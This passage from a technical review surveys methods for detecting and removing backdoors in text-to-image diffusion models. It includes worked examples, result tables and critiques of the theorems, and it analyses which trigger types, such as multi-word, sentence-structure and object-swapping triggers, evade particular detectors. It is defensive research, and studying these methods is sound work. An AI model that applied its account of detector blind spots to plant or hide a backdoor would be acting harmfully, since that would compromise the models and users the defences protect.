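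Wang and colleagues also chose the settings on one attack at a time and tested them on all five. DAA-S did best with settings chosen on Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion, with an average AUC of about 90.3% in both cases, compared with 87.7% when the settings were chosen on all five attacks. With settings from any of the other three attacks, it did worse than DAA-I. DAA-I varied less, but it did poorly on BadT2I even when the settings came from BadT2I itself, so a badly chosen threshold or window is unlikely to be the cause.

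The choice of window strongly affects DAA-S. On the training data, starting at step 1 gave an F1 above 80% for every window length the researchers tried. Starting at step 2 worked for short windows, but with s = 6 the F1 fell to 0.1%. An F1 that low means the detector caught almost no triggered prompts, probably because the researchers kept a threshold that no longer suited its scores.

DAA-S was less sensitive to other changes. It performed almost the same whether the whole generation took 10 steps or 200. Its F1 and AUC stayed above 95% for prompts of every length and reached nearly 100% for those over 60 tokens. It also scored above 90% when the researchers moved the backdoored text encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a heavily fine-tuned model called Realistic Vision. However, the tests of prompt length and base model used only the Rickrolling attack, on which every detector in the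 table already has a high AUC.

### SET: changing the attention and measuring the response

DAA leaves the generation alone and observes it. SET intervenes, an idea that *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* takes from backdoor detectors for other models that scale an input or a model's parameters and look at what happens to the predictions. SET scales the attention scores. If S = QKᵀ/√d is the table of scores between image regions and tokens, the layer's scaled response is

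R(λ) = softmax(λS)V.

With λ = 1, the layer works normally. A smaller λ reduces the differences between the scores, so the layer spreads its attention more evenly over the tokens. A larger λ increases the differences and concentrates the attention on the highest-scoring token.

In this example, a region has three tokens whose value vectors are the single numbers 1, 0 and 0.5. In the first case below, the tokens' scores are 2, 1 and 0, so the attention is divided among them. In the second, the scores are 6, 0 and 0, to imitate a trigger that dominates the region. The shift is the squared difference from the response at λ = 1.

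| Scores | λ | Attention weights | Response | Squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.030 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 7 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.083 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.077 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 7 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 |

The dominant token gives a larger shift than the divided case when λ is 0.2 and almost none when λ is 7. A detector that flagged only large shifts would therefore give opposite results at the two settings. SET keeps the shifts from all five values of λ it uses, two below 1 (0.2 and 0.3) and three above (7, 10 and 20).

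For each prompt, SET runs the suspicious model normally and records the responses of selected cross-attention layers during the first five denoising steps. It then repeats the run with each scaling factor λ and calculates the mean squared difference from the normal response. The prompt's response profile consists of the resulting 25 numbers per layer, one for every combination of λ and step. SET also scales the model's self-attention, through which image regions exchange information, but takes its measurements only from cross-attention.

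SET scales the attention scores before the softmax, which changes how the softmax divides attention among the tokens. If it multiplied the attention weights after the softmax instead, the whole response would grow by a factor of λ, and the shift would show only how large the response had been. In the paper's test, moving the multiplication outside the softmax reduced the AUROC from 95.1% to 45.7%.

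### Learning the region of harmless prompts

SET needs a rule for deciding which response profiles are suspicious. It learns this from 1,000 harmless prompts and no triggered ones. A small neural network g turns each standardised profile f into a point. SET takes the average of the harmless points, discards the few that lie farthest away, and calculates the average again to obtain a fixed centre c. It then trains g and a radius R to minimise

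R² + (1/νN) Σᵢ max(0, ‖g(fᵢ) − c‖² − R²).

Here N is the number of harmless prompts. The first term favours a small sphere around the centre, and the second adds a penalty for each harmless prompt outside it. ν controls how many prompts the sphere may leave out. At test time, SET flags any prompt whose squared distance from c is greater than R².

Suppose five harmless prompts have squared distances of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 9, and ν is 0.3. Setting R² to 9 includes them all and gives a loss of 9. Setting it to 2 leaves out the last prompt and gives a loss of 2 + 7/1.5, or about 6.7, so the smaller sphere is better. In the real method, the points also move as g is trained.

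SET learns its boundary from the responses of the model under inspection, so it can adapt to a checkpoint whose harmless prompts produce unusual attention. DAA uses a threshold chosen on other backdoored models, and T2IShield's uneven false alarms suggest that such thresholds can transfer badly.

### Why scaling might reveal a backdoor

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* supports the method with a theorem about small changes in λ. For one layer and one denoising step, the average squared shift for a class of prompts is approximately

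D(λ) ≈ Γ(λ − 1)²

when λ is close to 1. The coefficient Γ measures how sensitive the response is to scaling, and may differ between harmless and triggered prompts. If it does, their average shifts must also differ for every λ sufficiently close to 1, except at 1 itself.

With only two tokens, the sensitivity has a simple form:

dR/dλ = p₁p₂(a − b)(v₁ − v₂).

The tokens have attention weights p₁ and p₂, scores a and b, and values v₁ and v₂. A backdoor could change the sensitivity by altering any of these. A small change in λ has little effect if one token already has nearly all the attention, because p₁p₂ is then close to zero. It also has little effect if both tokens have the same value, whatever their weights.

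The theorem requires the response to vary smoothly with λ and its derivatives to have finite averages, which are mild conditions. The important assumption is that the two values of Γ differ. The paper does not derive this from how backdoors work, so whether it holds has to be tested by experiment. A backdoor that kept the same average sensitivity would satisfy every other assumption, but the theorem would not apply to it.

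Even if the averages differ, the individual scores could overlap too much for reliable detection. The theorem also applies only near λ = 1, while SET uses values from 0.2 to 20, and the paper acknowledges that the approximation may be inaccurate over that range. The theorem does give a reason not to fix the direction of the test in advance, because either class could have the larger Γ.

### What SET's results add up to

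The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For each attack there were 500 triggered and 500 harmless prompts. The cells give the AUROC (the same measure as AUC) and then the accuracy, in per cent, with IBA included in the average:

| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | EvilEdit | BadT2I | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
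| FTT | 99.9 / 85.7 | 73.3 / 67.6 | 36.3 / 42.4 | 72.3 / 64.4 | 64.5 / 60.0 |
| CDA | 99.9 / 98.4 | 96.1 / 86.8 | 45.0 / 49.7 | 99.8 / 97.0 | 69.3 / 76.2 |
| UFID | 37.4 / 50.1 | 99.9 / 99.8 | 49.0 / 51.8 | 28.7 / 50.1 | 45.7 / 60.4 |
| NaviT2I | 99.9 / 88.2 | 99.5 / 93.2 | 70.8 / 61.2 | 99.9 / 93.1 | 85.0 / 77.6 |
| DAA-I | 84.0 / 87.9 | 74.8 / 74.1 | 79.1 / 73.1 | 87.6 / 92.1 | 79.5 / 74.8 |
| DAA-S | 96.0 / 94.3 | 82.0 / 85.5 | 76.6 / 65.0 | 97.3 / 98.0 | 86.0 / 78.3 |
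| SET | 99.6 / 97.9 | 99.6 / 96.9 | 83.4 / 65.1 | 99.9 / 99.3 | 95.1 / 84.8 |

The reported gains of 9.1% in AUROC and 6.5% in accuracy are SET's leads, in percentage points, over DAA-S, the next-best detector on average. Without the IBA attack, NaviT2I becomes the strongest competitor in AUROC and SET's lead shrinks to about 3 points, while its accuracy lead over DAA-S falls to about 4 points.

On EvilEdit, SET has the best AUROC but an accuracy of only 65.1%, lower than DAA-I's 73.1%. SET therefore ranks the prompts fairly well, but the radius it learns from harmless prompts is a poor threshold for separating them from triggered ones. A detector could also gain some of its score on this test by responding to the mention of a cat, because all the triggered prompts contain the trigger "beautiful cat", while the harmless ones are random captions. DAA's dataset avoids this flaw.

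On BadT2I, DAA-S scores 61.3% in its own paper but 97.3% in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, and CDA likewise rises from 50.3% to 99.8%. This is probably because the two papers tested different backdoors under the same name. Wang and colleagues swapped one object for another, so their backdoor needed a particular word in the prompt. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* treats BadT2I as an attack that works with any caption, which suggests a target such as a patch or a style. We therefore can't take SET's 99.9% as evidence that it solves the object-swapping case in which DAA failed.

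A more serious concern is how sensitive SET is to its settings. The paper changed one setting at a time and reported the AUROC, starting from 95.1%:

| Change to SET | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 600 harmless training prompts instead of 1,000 | 37.8 |
| 800 harmless training prompts | 61.8 |
| 1,200 harmless training prompts | 44.5 |
| 1,500 harmless training prompts | 70.1 |
| No scaling of self-attention | 33.8 |
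| Only values of λ below 1 | 34.3 |
| Only values of λ above 1 | 77.6 |
| Measurements from all layers | 64.7 |

The paper explains that too few harmless prompts give an incomplete picture of normal behaviour, while too many add variation and enlarge the harmless region. That could account for a single peak at 1,000 prompts, but not for the sharp fall in performance at 1,200 and partial recovery at 1,500. Values below 50% are also strange, because they mean the detector ranks harmless prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. Other choices of denoising step gave values from 14.3% to 68.3%.

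One possible reason is that the training only rewards clustering harmless prompts tightly. The network isn't trained on which differences would separate a triggered prompt from harmless ones, so small changes could lead it to keep the wrong differences. Repeated runs with different random starting weights would show how much of the variation is chance.

This also weakens the claim that SET needs no knowledge of the attack. The detector trains without triggered prompts, but a defender needs them to measure the AUROC. Without them, the defender cannot tell whether a configuration reaches 95% or does worse than guessing. The paper's settings might transfer to another model, but its ablations are a reason to check this before relying on them.

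### Observing or probing

A passive detector such as DAA can work only if the backdoor leaves a visible trace during normal generation. DAA further assumes that the trace appears early, at the EOS token, and in a known direction. This assumption seems reasonable when the trigger replaces the whole image or the meaning of the whole prompt, but it is much less reliable when the trigger changes only one object. Making it gives the defender a score that is easy to interpret and takes only a few steps of one generation to compute.

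SET assumes less about the backdoor. The triggered response may look normal until the attention is scaled, and may then shift more or less than a harmless one. SET may therefore detect backdoors that leave no obvious trace, but it needs extra passes through the model.

SET depends more heavily on the harmless prompts it is trained on, however, because it treats anything unlike them as suspicious. MS-COCO captions are plain descriptions of photographs, whereas people who use image generators often write long lists of styles, artists and camera settings. A defender who trains SET on captions may find that it flags such prompts just for being unusual. The reported accuracy was measured on captions, so it is little help in estimating how often this would happen.

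## Testing a prompt word by word and disabling the trigger

DAA and SET give each prompt one overall score, so the defender cannot see which word caused an alarm. Other detectors test each word separately. If one word affects the model far more than its meaning would justify, it is probably the trigger, and the defender can try to disable it. NaviT2I, from Zhai and colleagues, measures each word's effect on the activity of the image network. GrainPS (Fine-grained Prompt Screening), from Xu and colleagues, compares the keys and values that the network computes from the text.

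### NaviT2I: masking one token at a time

The idea for NaviT2I came from the word-blanking experiment that showed where trigger dominance fails, in which Zhai and colleagues measured the share of neurons whose output exceeded a set level. In all four backdoored models, blanking the trigger changed this share more than blanking an ordinary word in a harmless prompt. The gap was clearest in the first denoising steps and wider for Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion than for BadT2I and EvilEdit.

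Those were averages over many prompts. To judge a single prompt, NaviT2I needs a finer measurement, which it makes in five steps:

1. Replace one token with a padding token, an empty filler. Do this in turn for every token except stopwords (very common words such as "a" and "of").
2. Run only the first denoising step, once for the original prompt c and once for each masked version cₖ, always from the same starting noise.
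3. In every layer, take the average absolute difference between the outputs for c and cₖ. Add up the layers to get δₖ. (In convolutional layers, average over the image positions first.)
4. Divide by the change in the encoded text: Vₖ = δₖ / ‖T(c) − T(cₖ)‖, where T is the text encoder.
5. Compute the prompt's score S, which is the largest Vₖ divided by the mean of those below the 75th percentile.

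Step 4 uses division because some words rightly matter more than others. Masking "dog" in "a small dog" changes the picture more than masking "small", but it also changes the encoded text more. A trigger should stand out because the network responds out of proportion to the change in the encoded text. NaviT2I detects Rickrolling almost perfectly, even though Rickrolling's backdoor is in the text encoder, where masking the trigger changes the encoding a great deal and the division might be expected to hide it.

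Suppose a prompt has six content tokens with V values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0. The 75th percentile is 1.175, so the mean excludes the two largest values. The other four average 1.0, and S is 4.0. If the largest value were 1.3 instead, S would be 1.3.

The defender then computes S for a set of harmless prompts and flags any prompt whose score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above their mean. If harmless prompts averaged 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold would be 1.76. Zhai and colleagues assume the defender has a limited number of harmless prompts but don't say how many. A hundred would be enough to estimate the mean to within about a tenth of a standard deviation. The multiplier of 1.2 is low enough that, if the scores were normally distributed, 11.5% of harmless prompts would be flagged.

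### Why the first step might be enough

Measuring only the first step saves most of the work of generating an image. A caption with six content words needs about seven passes through the UNet instead of 50. Zhai and colleagues justify the shortcut with a theorem about how much the prompt can affect the predicted noise:

‖ε(xₜ, t, c) − ε(xₜ, t, c′)‖ ≤ O((1/α) · exp(−1/(2σₜ²))).

Here c and c′ are any two prompts, xₜ is the partly denoised image and σₜ is its remaining noise level. The difference that changing the prompt can make shrinks exponentially as the noise disappears.

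The theorem assumes that the training set is finite and that the model has reached the lowest possible training error on it. It also assumes that every prompt gives every training image a probability between α and 1 − α, so no prompt rules an image in or out. Under these assumptions, the model's estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of the training images. The weights are larger for images that match the prompt and for images close to the partly denoised one. Once little noise remains, the closest image has almost all the weight, whatever the prompt.

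This explains why late steps should carry little information about the prompt, but it supports using the first step less strongly than it appears to. With a billion training images, α is at most one in a billion because the probabilities add up to one, so the factor 1/α is at least a billion. If the hidden constants are set to one, the exponential cancels this factor only when σₜ falls below about 0.16. The bound therefore does not show that the first step is better than, for example, the tenth. It also applies to any pair of prompts, so it does not explain why a trigger should stand out from other words. Finally, an EvilEdit model does not meet the training assumption, because the attacker edits its weights directly.

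The experiments are better evidence. In the prompt-switching test, the early steps determined the image, and NaviT2I's AUC fell as Zhai and colleagues measured later steps.

The best steps for detecting a backdoor depend on what the detector measures. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* presents NDDL, which scores a prompt by how far its generation departs from a learned pattern of normal generation. On BadT2I, NDDL worked best in steps 16 to 30 and worst in steps 1 to 15. This is consistent with Zhai and colleagues' findings, because a small early change in direction may take several steps to produce an unusual path.

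Some backdoors may also take effect after the early denoising steps. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested one made with the personalisation tool DreamBooth. This backdoor barely disturbed the predicted noise in the early steps but had a clearer effect in the middle and later ones. NaviT2I's AUC on it was 65.8%.

### NaviT2I's results

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and captions from MS-COCO, with 500 triggered and 500 harmless prompts for each attack. Figures are in per cent:

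| Attack | What the trigger changes | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | Entire image | 99.9 | 91.2 |
| Rickrolling, attribute | Style | 99.8 | 91.8 |
| VillanDiffusion, "kitty" | Entire image | 98.9 | 94.5 |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | Entire image | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| BadT2I, invisible character | Patch | 97.0 | 91.4 |
| BadT2I, sentence | Patch | 89.7 | 79.2 |
| Personalisation, "* car" | Object | 99.8 | 95.6 |
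| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | Object | 85.5 | 71.7 |
| Average | | 96.3 | 89.3 |

CDA, the best of the older detectors in this test, averaged an AUC of 78.0% and an accuracy of 67.6%. NaviT2I does not rely on trigger dominance, and its results on style, patch and object backdoors support that design. It is weaker when the trigger has several parts, such as "I like this photo." or "beautiful cat". Masking one token at a time can still work on these triggers, because a backdoor that needs every part of its trigger fails when any part is masked. The method would not test a trigger made entirely of stopwords.

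The published figures also disagree most for EvilEdit. NaviT2I's AUC against it is 85.5% in the NaviT2I paper, 74.8% in the tests by Wang, Gu and colleagues, 70.8% in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* and 95.5% in the NDDL paper. One possible reason is the choice of triggered prompts, since a detector can hardly find a backdoor on prompts where the backdoor has no effect. Zhai and colleagues kept only prompts on which EvilEdit had worked, whereas the EvilEdit model that Wang, Gu and colleagues used in their repair tests produced its target for only 46.8% of triggered prompts.

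NaviT2I uses ordinary layer outputs, so it can also run on the transformer-based Stable Diffusion 3.5. Zhai and colleagues reported an AUC of 99.9% and an accuracy of 88.7% for whole-prompt Rickrolling, and 82.8% and 74.3% for the attribute version. In the NDDL tests of Rickrolling on the same model, NaviT2I had an AUC of 82.5%. Both papers used only Rickrolling in these tests, which changes the text encoder and leaves the transformer clean, so the results don't show how well NaviT2I would detect a backdoor inside the transformer.

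### GrainPS: checking objects against their meanings

The mismatch between word and object that FTT and CDA miss appears in the cross-attention keys and values, the projections that carry each word's meaning into the image network. In a clean model, "beautiful cat" and "cat" have similar projections. In an EvilEdit model with "beautiful cat" as its trigger, the two phrases' projections differ sharply, because the attacker has altered the projection matrices to make the trigger's projections resemble the target's. Xu and colleagues found a similar shift under Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and the personalisation attack.

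GrainPS first uses a grammar tool to pick out the object words in the prompt, such as "cat" and "people". It pairs every word with every object word, which gives N × K pairs for a prompt of N words and K object words. It then encodes each pair and the object word alone, and computes the cosine similarity of their projections, averaged over all cross-attention layers.

A low similarity can be innocent. A motorcycle store is quite a different thing from a store in general, so its projection should differ too. GrainPS therefore makes the same comparison in BERT, a separate language model, and subtracts the result to get the semantics alignment score:

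SA = similarity in the image model − similarity in BERT.

These invented figures show the effect:

| Pair | Object word | Image model | BERT | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful cat | cat | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.40 |
| motorcycle store | store | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| beautiful people | people | 0.85 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

In the image model alone, the first two pairs look almost equally suspicious. After the subtraction, only "beautiful cat" does.

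GrainPS adds 1 to a word's count for each of its pairs with an SA below −0.29, or 2 if the paired words are neighbours in the prompt. According to the paper, it flags the prompt and identifies the word as the likely trigger when the count exceeds 2. Read literally, this rule would miss a prompt in which "beautiful" disturbs only the neighbouring "cat", because the count would be exactly 2. GrainPS detected about nine in ten EvilEdit prompts, so the program presumably also flags a count of 2.

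To set the threshold, Xu and colleagues ran 1,000 harmless captions through a pre-trained model, scored all the pairs from them, and averaged the lowest 5% of the scores. Ten captions would have been enough, since the threshold stayed between −0.275 and −0.291 for samples of 10 to 10,000.

Requiring more than one pair below the threshold reduces false alarms from pairs that fall below it by chance. A prompt with ten words and four object words has 40 pairs. If 2% of harmless pairs fall below the threshold, which is plausible when the threshold is the average of the lowest 5%, a harmless prompt of this size will contain 0.8 such pairs on average. When Xu and colleagues flagged prompts on a single pair, the F1 for identifying EvilEdit's trigger fell from 83.6% to 73.7%. Leaving out BERT instead reduced it to 79.4%.

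Xu and colleagues tested GrainPS on the same models and prompts as T2IShield. The last column is the false alarm rate that the average precision and recall imply. All figures are in per cent:

| Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.1 | 94.5 | 96.7 | 1 |
| VillanDiffusion | 94.2 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 6 |
| Personalisation | 91.0 | 86.9 | 88.4 | 9 |
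| EvilEdit | 84.0 | 90.6 | 86.9 | 17 |

For EvilEdit, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%. NaviT2I reached 72% in its own paper, although the two papers used different backdoored models. The advantage makes sense because GrainPS directly examines the projections that EvilEdit alters.

The same focus limits which backdoors GrainPS can find. A backdoor that stamps a patch in the corner can work without changing the meaning of any object word, and Xu and colleagues did not test GrainPS on BadT2I. GrainPS also encodes only two words at a time, so no pair contains all of a longer trigger such as "I love diffusion".

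### Finding the trigger in a flagged prompt

NaviT2I and GrainPS identify a suspected trigger during detection. FTT and CDA do not, so T2IShield then uses a binary search to find the trigger. Wang and colleagues assume that any part of the prompt containing the trigger still produces the target.

The search generates a picture from the first half of the prompt and compares it with the original picture, using CLIP to measure similarity. If the similarity is above 0.85, the search keeps that half. Otherwise it tries the second half. It repeats this on the half it kept until one token remains. If neither half produces a similar picture, it stops and treats the alarm as false.

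Take the prompt "three old books beside a latte and spoon" in a model where "latte" produces a hacker. The original picture shows the hacker, and with invented similarities the search runs as follows:

| Round | Words tried | Picture | Similarity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | three old books beside | Books | 0.52 | Discard |
| 1 | a latte and spoon | Hacker | 0.96 | Keep |
| 2 | a latte | Hacker | 0.95 | Keep |
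| 3 | a | Something unrelated | 0.48 | Discard |
| 3 | latte | Hacker | 0.94 | Trigger found |

This search took five new pictures. An eight-word prompt needs between three and six when the search succeeds.

In an EvilEdit model where "beautiful cat" produces a zebra, the first cut of the prompt "she painted one beautiful cat in the garden" separates the two trigger words. "She painted one beautiful" doesn't mention a cat, and "cat in the garden" produces an ordinary cat. If neither picture is similar enough to the original, the search dismisses a correct alarm. If the second picture is similar enough because of the garden, the search continues but can only end on a wrong or incomplete answer. Making the first cut elsewhere would not help, because a search that continues down to one token must eventually separate the two words.

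A trigger based on sentence structure fails for a similar reason, since half a sentence rarely has the structure of the whole. Object-level backdoors add another difficulty because even a half that contains the complete trigger loses the rest of the scene, so its picture may not look much like the original.

Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 86.4% for the search on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 harmless prompts. They tested it against Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, two attacks that fit the search's assumption. When Xu and colleagues repeated the test, they got an F1 of 79.1% on Rickrolling and 91.1% on VillanDiffusion, but 9.4% on the personalisation attack and zero on EvilEdit.

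NDDL avoids cutting up the prompt. It replaces each word in turn with several words that carry little meaning and takes the median drop in its anomaly score. If the drop is large, the original word was probably part of the trigger. NDDL uses several replacements because any single one might itself disturb the model, and it first discards candidates that noticeably change the scores of harmless prompts. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* compares how often, in per cent, each method identified every token of the trigger:

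| Trigger | Binary search | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token (BadT2I) | 86.8 | 96.8 | 98.8 |
| "cool car" (LoRA attack) | 81.3 | 96.8 | 98.5 |
| Special character (Rickrolling) | 89.2 | 93.3 | 96.0 |
| Sentence (BadT2I) | 73.8 | 81.5 | 89.2 |

The binary search's 81.3% on "cool car" is hard to explain. A search that ends on one token cannot return both words, so the test presumably used a modified version. For all three methods, the sentence trigger was the hardest to recover.

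### Editing the trigger out of the model

A defender who has found the trigger could block every prompt that contains it. Repairing the model removes the need for a filter and protects anyone who later receives a copy. Ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors. In *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), it weakened them only gradually, and the attack in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) still succeeded over 90% of the time after fine-tuning.

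Wang and colleagues instead tried two existing tools for changing what a model associates with a word. ReFACT edits the text encoder, while UCE edits the cross-attention layers. They used both to give the trigger the same representation as an empty prompt, so that it would no longer influence the picture.

They tested 16 triggers from Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, with 100 prompts each. ReFACT reduced the average attack success rate from 97% to 1%, and UCE reduced it to 20%. UCE reduced the rate to zero for all eight Rickrolling triggers, but "coffee", "kitty" and "mignneko" still worked every time.

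A repair can remove the target without restoring the requested picture, so Wang and colleagues also used CLIP to compare the repaired model's pictures with those from the same prompts without a trigger. The similarity rose from 0.52 to 0.85 with ReFACT but only to 0.53 with UCE, which had stopped the Rickrolling attacks by damaging the pictures. Wang and colleagues suggest that tools like UCE suit meaningful words, and that a meaningless trigger is easier to edit in the text encoder than in cross-attention.

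ReFACT's success depended on the kind of trigger. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested both tools on four other backdoors, along with their own repair method, TNC-Detox. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The last column is the average FID on harmless prompts, measured against a clean model, where lower is better:

| Repair | BadT2I, one token | BadT2I, sentence | EvilEdit | DreamBooth | Average | FID |
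|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 46.8 | 92.9 | 84.9 | 42.9 |
| ReFACT | 0.5 | 74.5 | 37.3 | 81.7 | 48.5 | 43.0 |
| UCE | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 91.4 | 23.2 | 90.2 |
| TNC-Detox | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 42.4 |

ReFACT again removed the one-token trigger cleanly but left most of the sentence and DreamBooth backdoors working. UCE stopped three of the four attacks but badly damaged ordinary pictures in two of those three cases.

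Both tools require the exact trigger. If the search wrongly identifies a harmless word, the edit removes that word's meaning from the model. Even a correct edit does this when the trigger is an ordinary word. If the trigger is "coffee", for example, the edit disables the backdoor, but the model can no longer draw coffee on request.

### Teaching the model to ignore the trigger

In *Sealing The Backdoor*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025) use the backdoored model to correct itself. Their method, SKD-CAG, relies on the model still behaving normally without the trigger. It gives the model a clean prompt and records the predicted noise and attention maps. Then it adds the trigger to the prompt and trains the UNet to produce the same noise and maps. The noise and attention-map terms of the loss have equal weight.

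The clean prompt has no attention map for the trigger itself, so the method needs an invented target for that token. The paper tries random noise, a blank map and the map of a random word. All the tests used BadT2I backdoors and 100 triggered prompts, and people judged whether the patch or the black-and-white style was gone. The figures show how often it was, in per cent:

| Method | Patch | Style |
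|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure, an older editing method | 20 | 59 |
| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with the correct pictures | 97 | 81 |
| Matching the predicted noise only | 97 | 90 |
| SKD-CAG, random noise | 100 | 85 |
| SKD-CAG, blank map | 98 | 93 |
| SKD-CAG, random word's map | 45 | 76 |

The abstract's figures of 100% and 93% come from different versions of the method. A defender who does not know the backdoor's target cannot choose the best version for it, so the blank map's 98% and 93% are a fairer estimate of performance. On the style backdoor, the blank map scored three points higher than matching the noise alone, but with 100 prompts that difference could easily be chance.

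SKD-CAG requires the trigger, or possibly only part of it, but not a clean model or the original training data. For the patch backdoor with the trigger "New Trigger", training on "New" alone removed the patch in 99% of cases, and training on "Trigger" alone removed it in 95%. This suggests that a defender who finds only part of a phrase may still be able to remove the backdoor, although the result covers only one trigger and one kind of target. A trigger made of sentence structure would be harder to handle, since there is no word to add or remove.

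### Repairs that do not need the trigger

TNC-Detox requires one correctly flagged prompt, but the defender doesn't have to identify which part of it is the trigger. A language model adds descriptions of scenery, objects or style before or after the prompt without changing the original wording. Wang, Gu and colleagues make 100 such variants, all of which still contain the trigger. A clean reference model and the backdoored model then each generate an image for every variant.

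The defender fine-tunes the backdoored model for 50 training steps on these pictures. One part of the loss trains the model, when given the triggered prompt, to remove noise from the reference pictures as a normal model would. The other part pushes apart its noise predictions for the reference picture and the backdoored one. Without this second part, the average attack success rate was 39.2% instead of 1.5%.

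The training covers only the denoising steps that the detector flagged as abnormal, which were the first 20% of generation for BadT2I and the first 60% for EvilEdit and DreamBooth. When the researchers trained on all the steps, the success rate was still 29.7% on average. On the sentence trigger, however, training four times as long lowered the rate to 0.3%, with some loss of picture quality. Restricting the steps therefore seems mainly to make the repair faster and less damaging to picture quality.

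The method needs a reference model that draws the flagged prompt correctly, which is a demanding requirement. The reference can have backdoors that this prompt doesn't trigger, and the defender can check its output by looking at a few pictures. In the main tests, the reference was the clean Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same base model as the backdoored ones. Someone with a clean copy of the same model might use that instead of repairing the backdoored one. The method makes more sense for a company whose own model has abilities the reference lacks. The researchers tested a case closer to this by repairing an SDXL model with version 1.4 as the reference.

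*PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the prompt. The new caption describes a similar picture in quite different words and adds a few unobtrusive details. This is meant to remove the trigger and move the prompt away from nearby words that the backdoor has affected. PEPPER requires no knowledge of the trigger, no training and no access to the weights, and it works best against attacks on the text encoder. Its drawback is that it rewrites every prompt, including those whose exact wording matters, unless a detector first picks out the suspicious ones.

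## Checks that do not read attention maps

A customer of a hosted service sees only the generated images, not the attention maps or layer outputs. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector designed for this situation. Two detectors from 2026 need more access but use signals other than attention. Another approach skips detection and rewrites every prompt to try to break any trigger it contains.

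### UFID: varying the prompt and comparing the pictures

UFID relies on trigger dominance. It makes four variations of the prompt by adding an unrelated phrase to each, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", and generates a picture from the original and each variation. In a clean model, the added phrases should change the picture. If the prompt contains a trigger that fixes the whole image, all five pictures will show the target.

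CLIP then turns each picture into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors shows how alike the pictures are. Guan and colleagues treat the pictures as points in a graph and link every pair, with the similarity as the weight of the link. The suspicion score is the graph density, which is the average weight:

density = (sum of the similarities of all pairs) / (number of pairs).

(The published formula divides by twice the number of pairs, so identical pictures would score 0.5. The version here gives them 1, which matches the scale of the threshold.)

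To set the threshold, the defender generates one picture from each of 20 harmless prompts and calculates each picture's average similarity to the other 19. The threshold is the highest of these averages.

The following example uses invented similarities, a threshold of 0.70 and only three pictures per prompt:

| Prompt | Similarities of the three pairs | Density | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: "a boat on a lake" | 0.62, 0.58, 0.45 | 0.55 | No |
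| Trigger replaces the whole picture with a hacker | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Trigger turns a cat in a street into a zebra | 0.66, 0.60, 0.48 | 0.58 | No |
| Harmless: "passport photo of a bald man, white background" | 0.90, 0.86, 0.85 | 0.87 | Yes |

UFID misses the zebra because the rest of the picture still follows the prompt. When UFID adds "Iron Man" to the prompt, the model can draw Iron Man next to the zebra, just as a clean model would draw him next to the cat.

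The passport photo causes a false alarm because its prompt leaves the model little to vary. UFID can't distinguish a trigger that fixes the picture from a description that does the same. Its threshold probably makes this worse because it is set using 20 harmless pictures from different prompts, while the pictures being tested come from prompts that share most of their wording. Guan and colleagues tested UFID on face descriptions and on Pokémon captions. Within either set, even pictures from different prompts resemble one another, so the threshold would have been fairly high. A service with more varied prompts would get a lower threshold, and more of its narrow prompts would cause false alarms.

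Guan and colleagues also offer a theorem, according to which harmless pictures vary more than backdoored ones after a disturbance. It assumes that

σ_c ≥ σ_b + ρ²,

where σ_c and σ_b are the variances of harmless and backdoored pictures, and ρ² is the variance of the disturbed starting noise. A lemma says that the disturbance divides both picture variances by ρ², so their difference becomes (σ_c − σ_b)/ρ², which is at least 1. This is the assumption in another form, so the theorem gives no independent reason to believe that backdoored pictures vary less. It also concerns noise added to the starting noise, whereas a text-to-image defender adds phrases to a prompt.

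### How well UFID works

With face descriptions as prompts, UFID's AUC was 96% for VillanDiffusion, 90% for whole-prompt Rickrolling, 87% for the attribute version and 82% for a personalisation attack. With Pokémon captions, the AUCs were within two points of these. AUC depended heavily on which network compared the pictures. For VillanDiffusion with Pokémon captions, four versions of CLIP gave AUCs of 90% to 97%, but two networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection gave only 64% and 68%.

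Other groups have confirmed the result for VillanDiffusion, with AUCs above 95%. For Rickrolling, however, UFID scored 37.4% in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* and 98.3% in the tests of DAA. Each group chose its own targets and prompts, which may explain part of this range, but the range is too wide for a defender to rely on any one figure.

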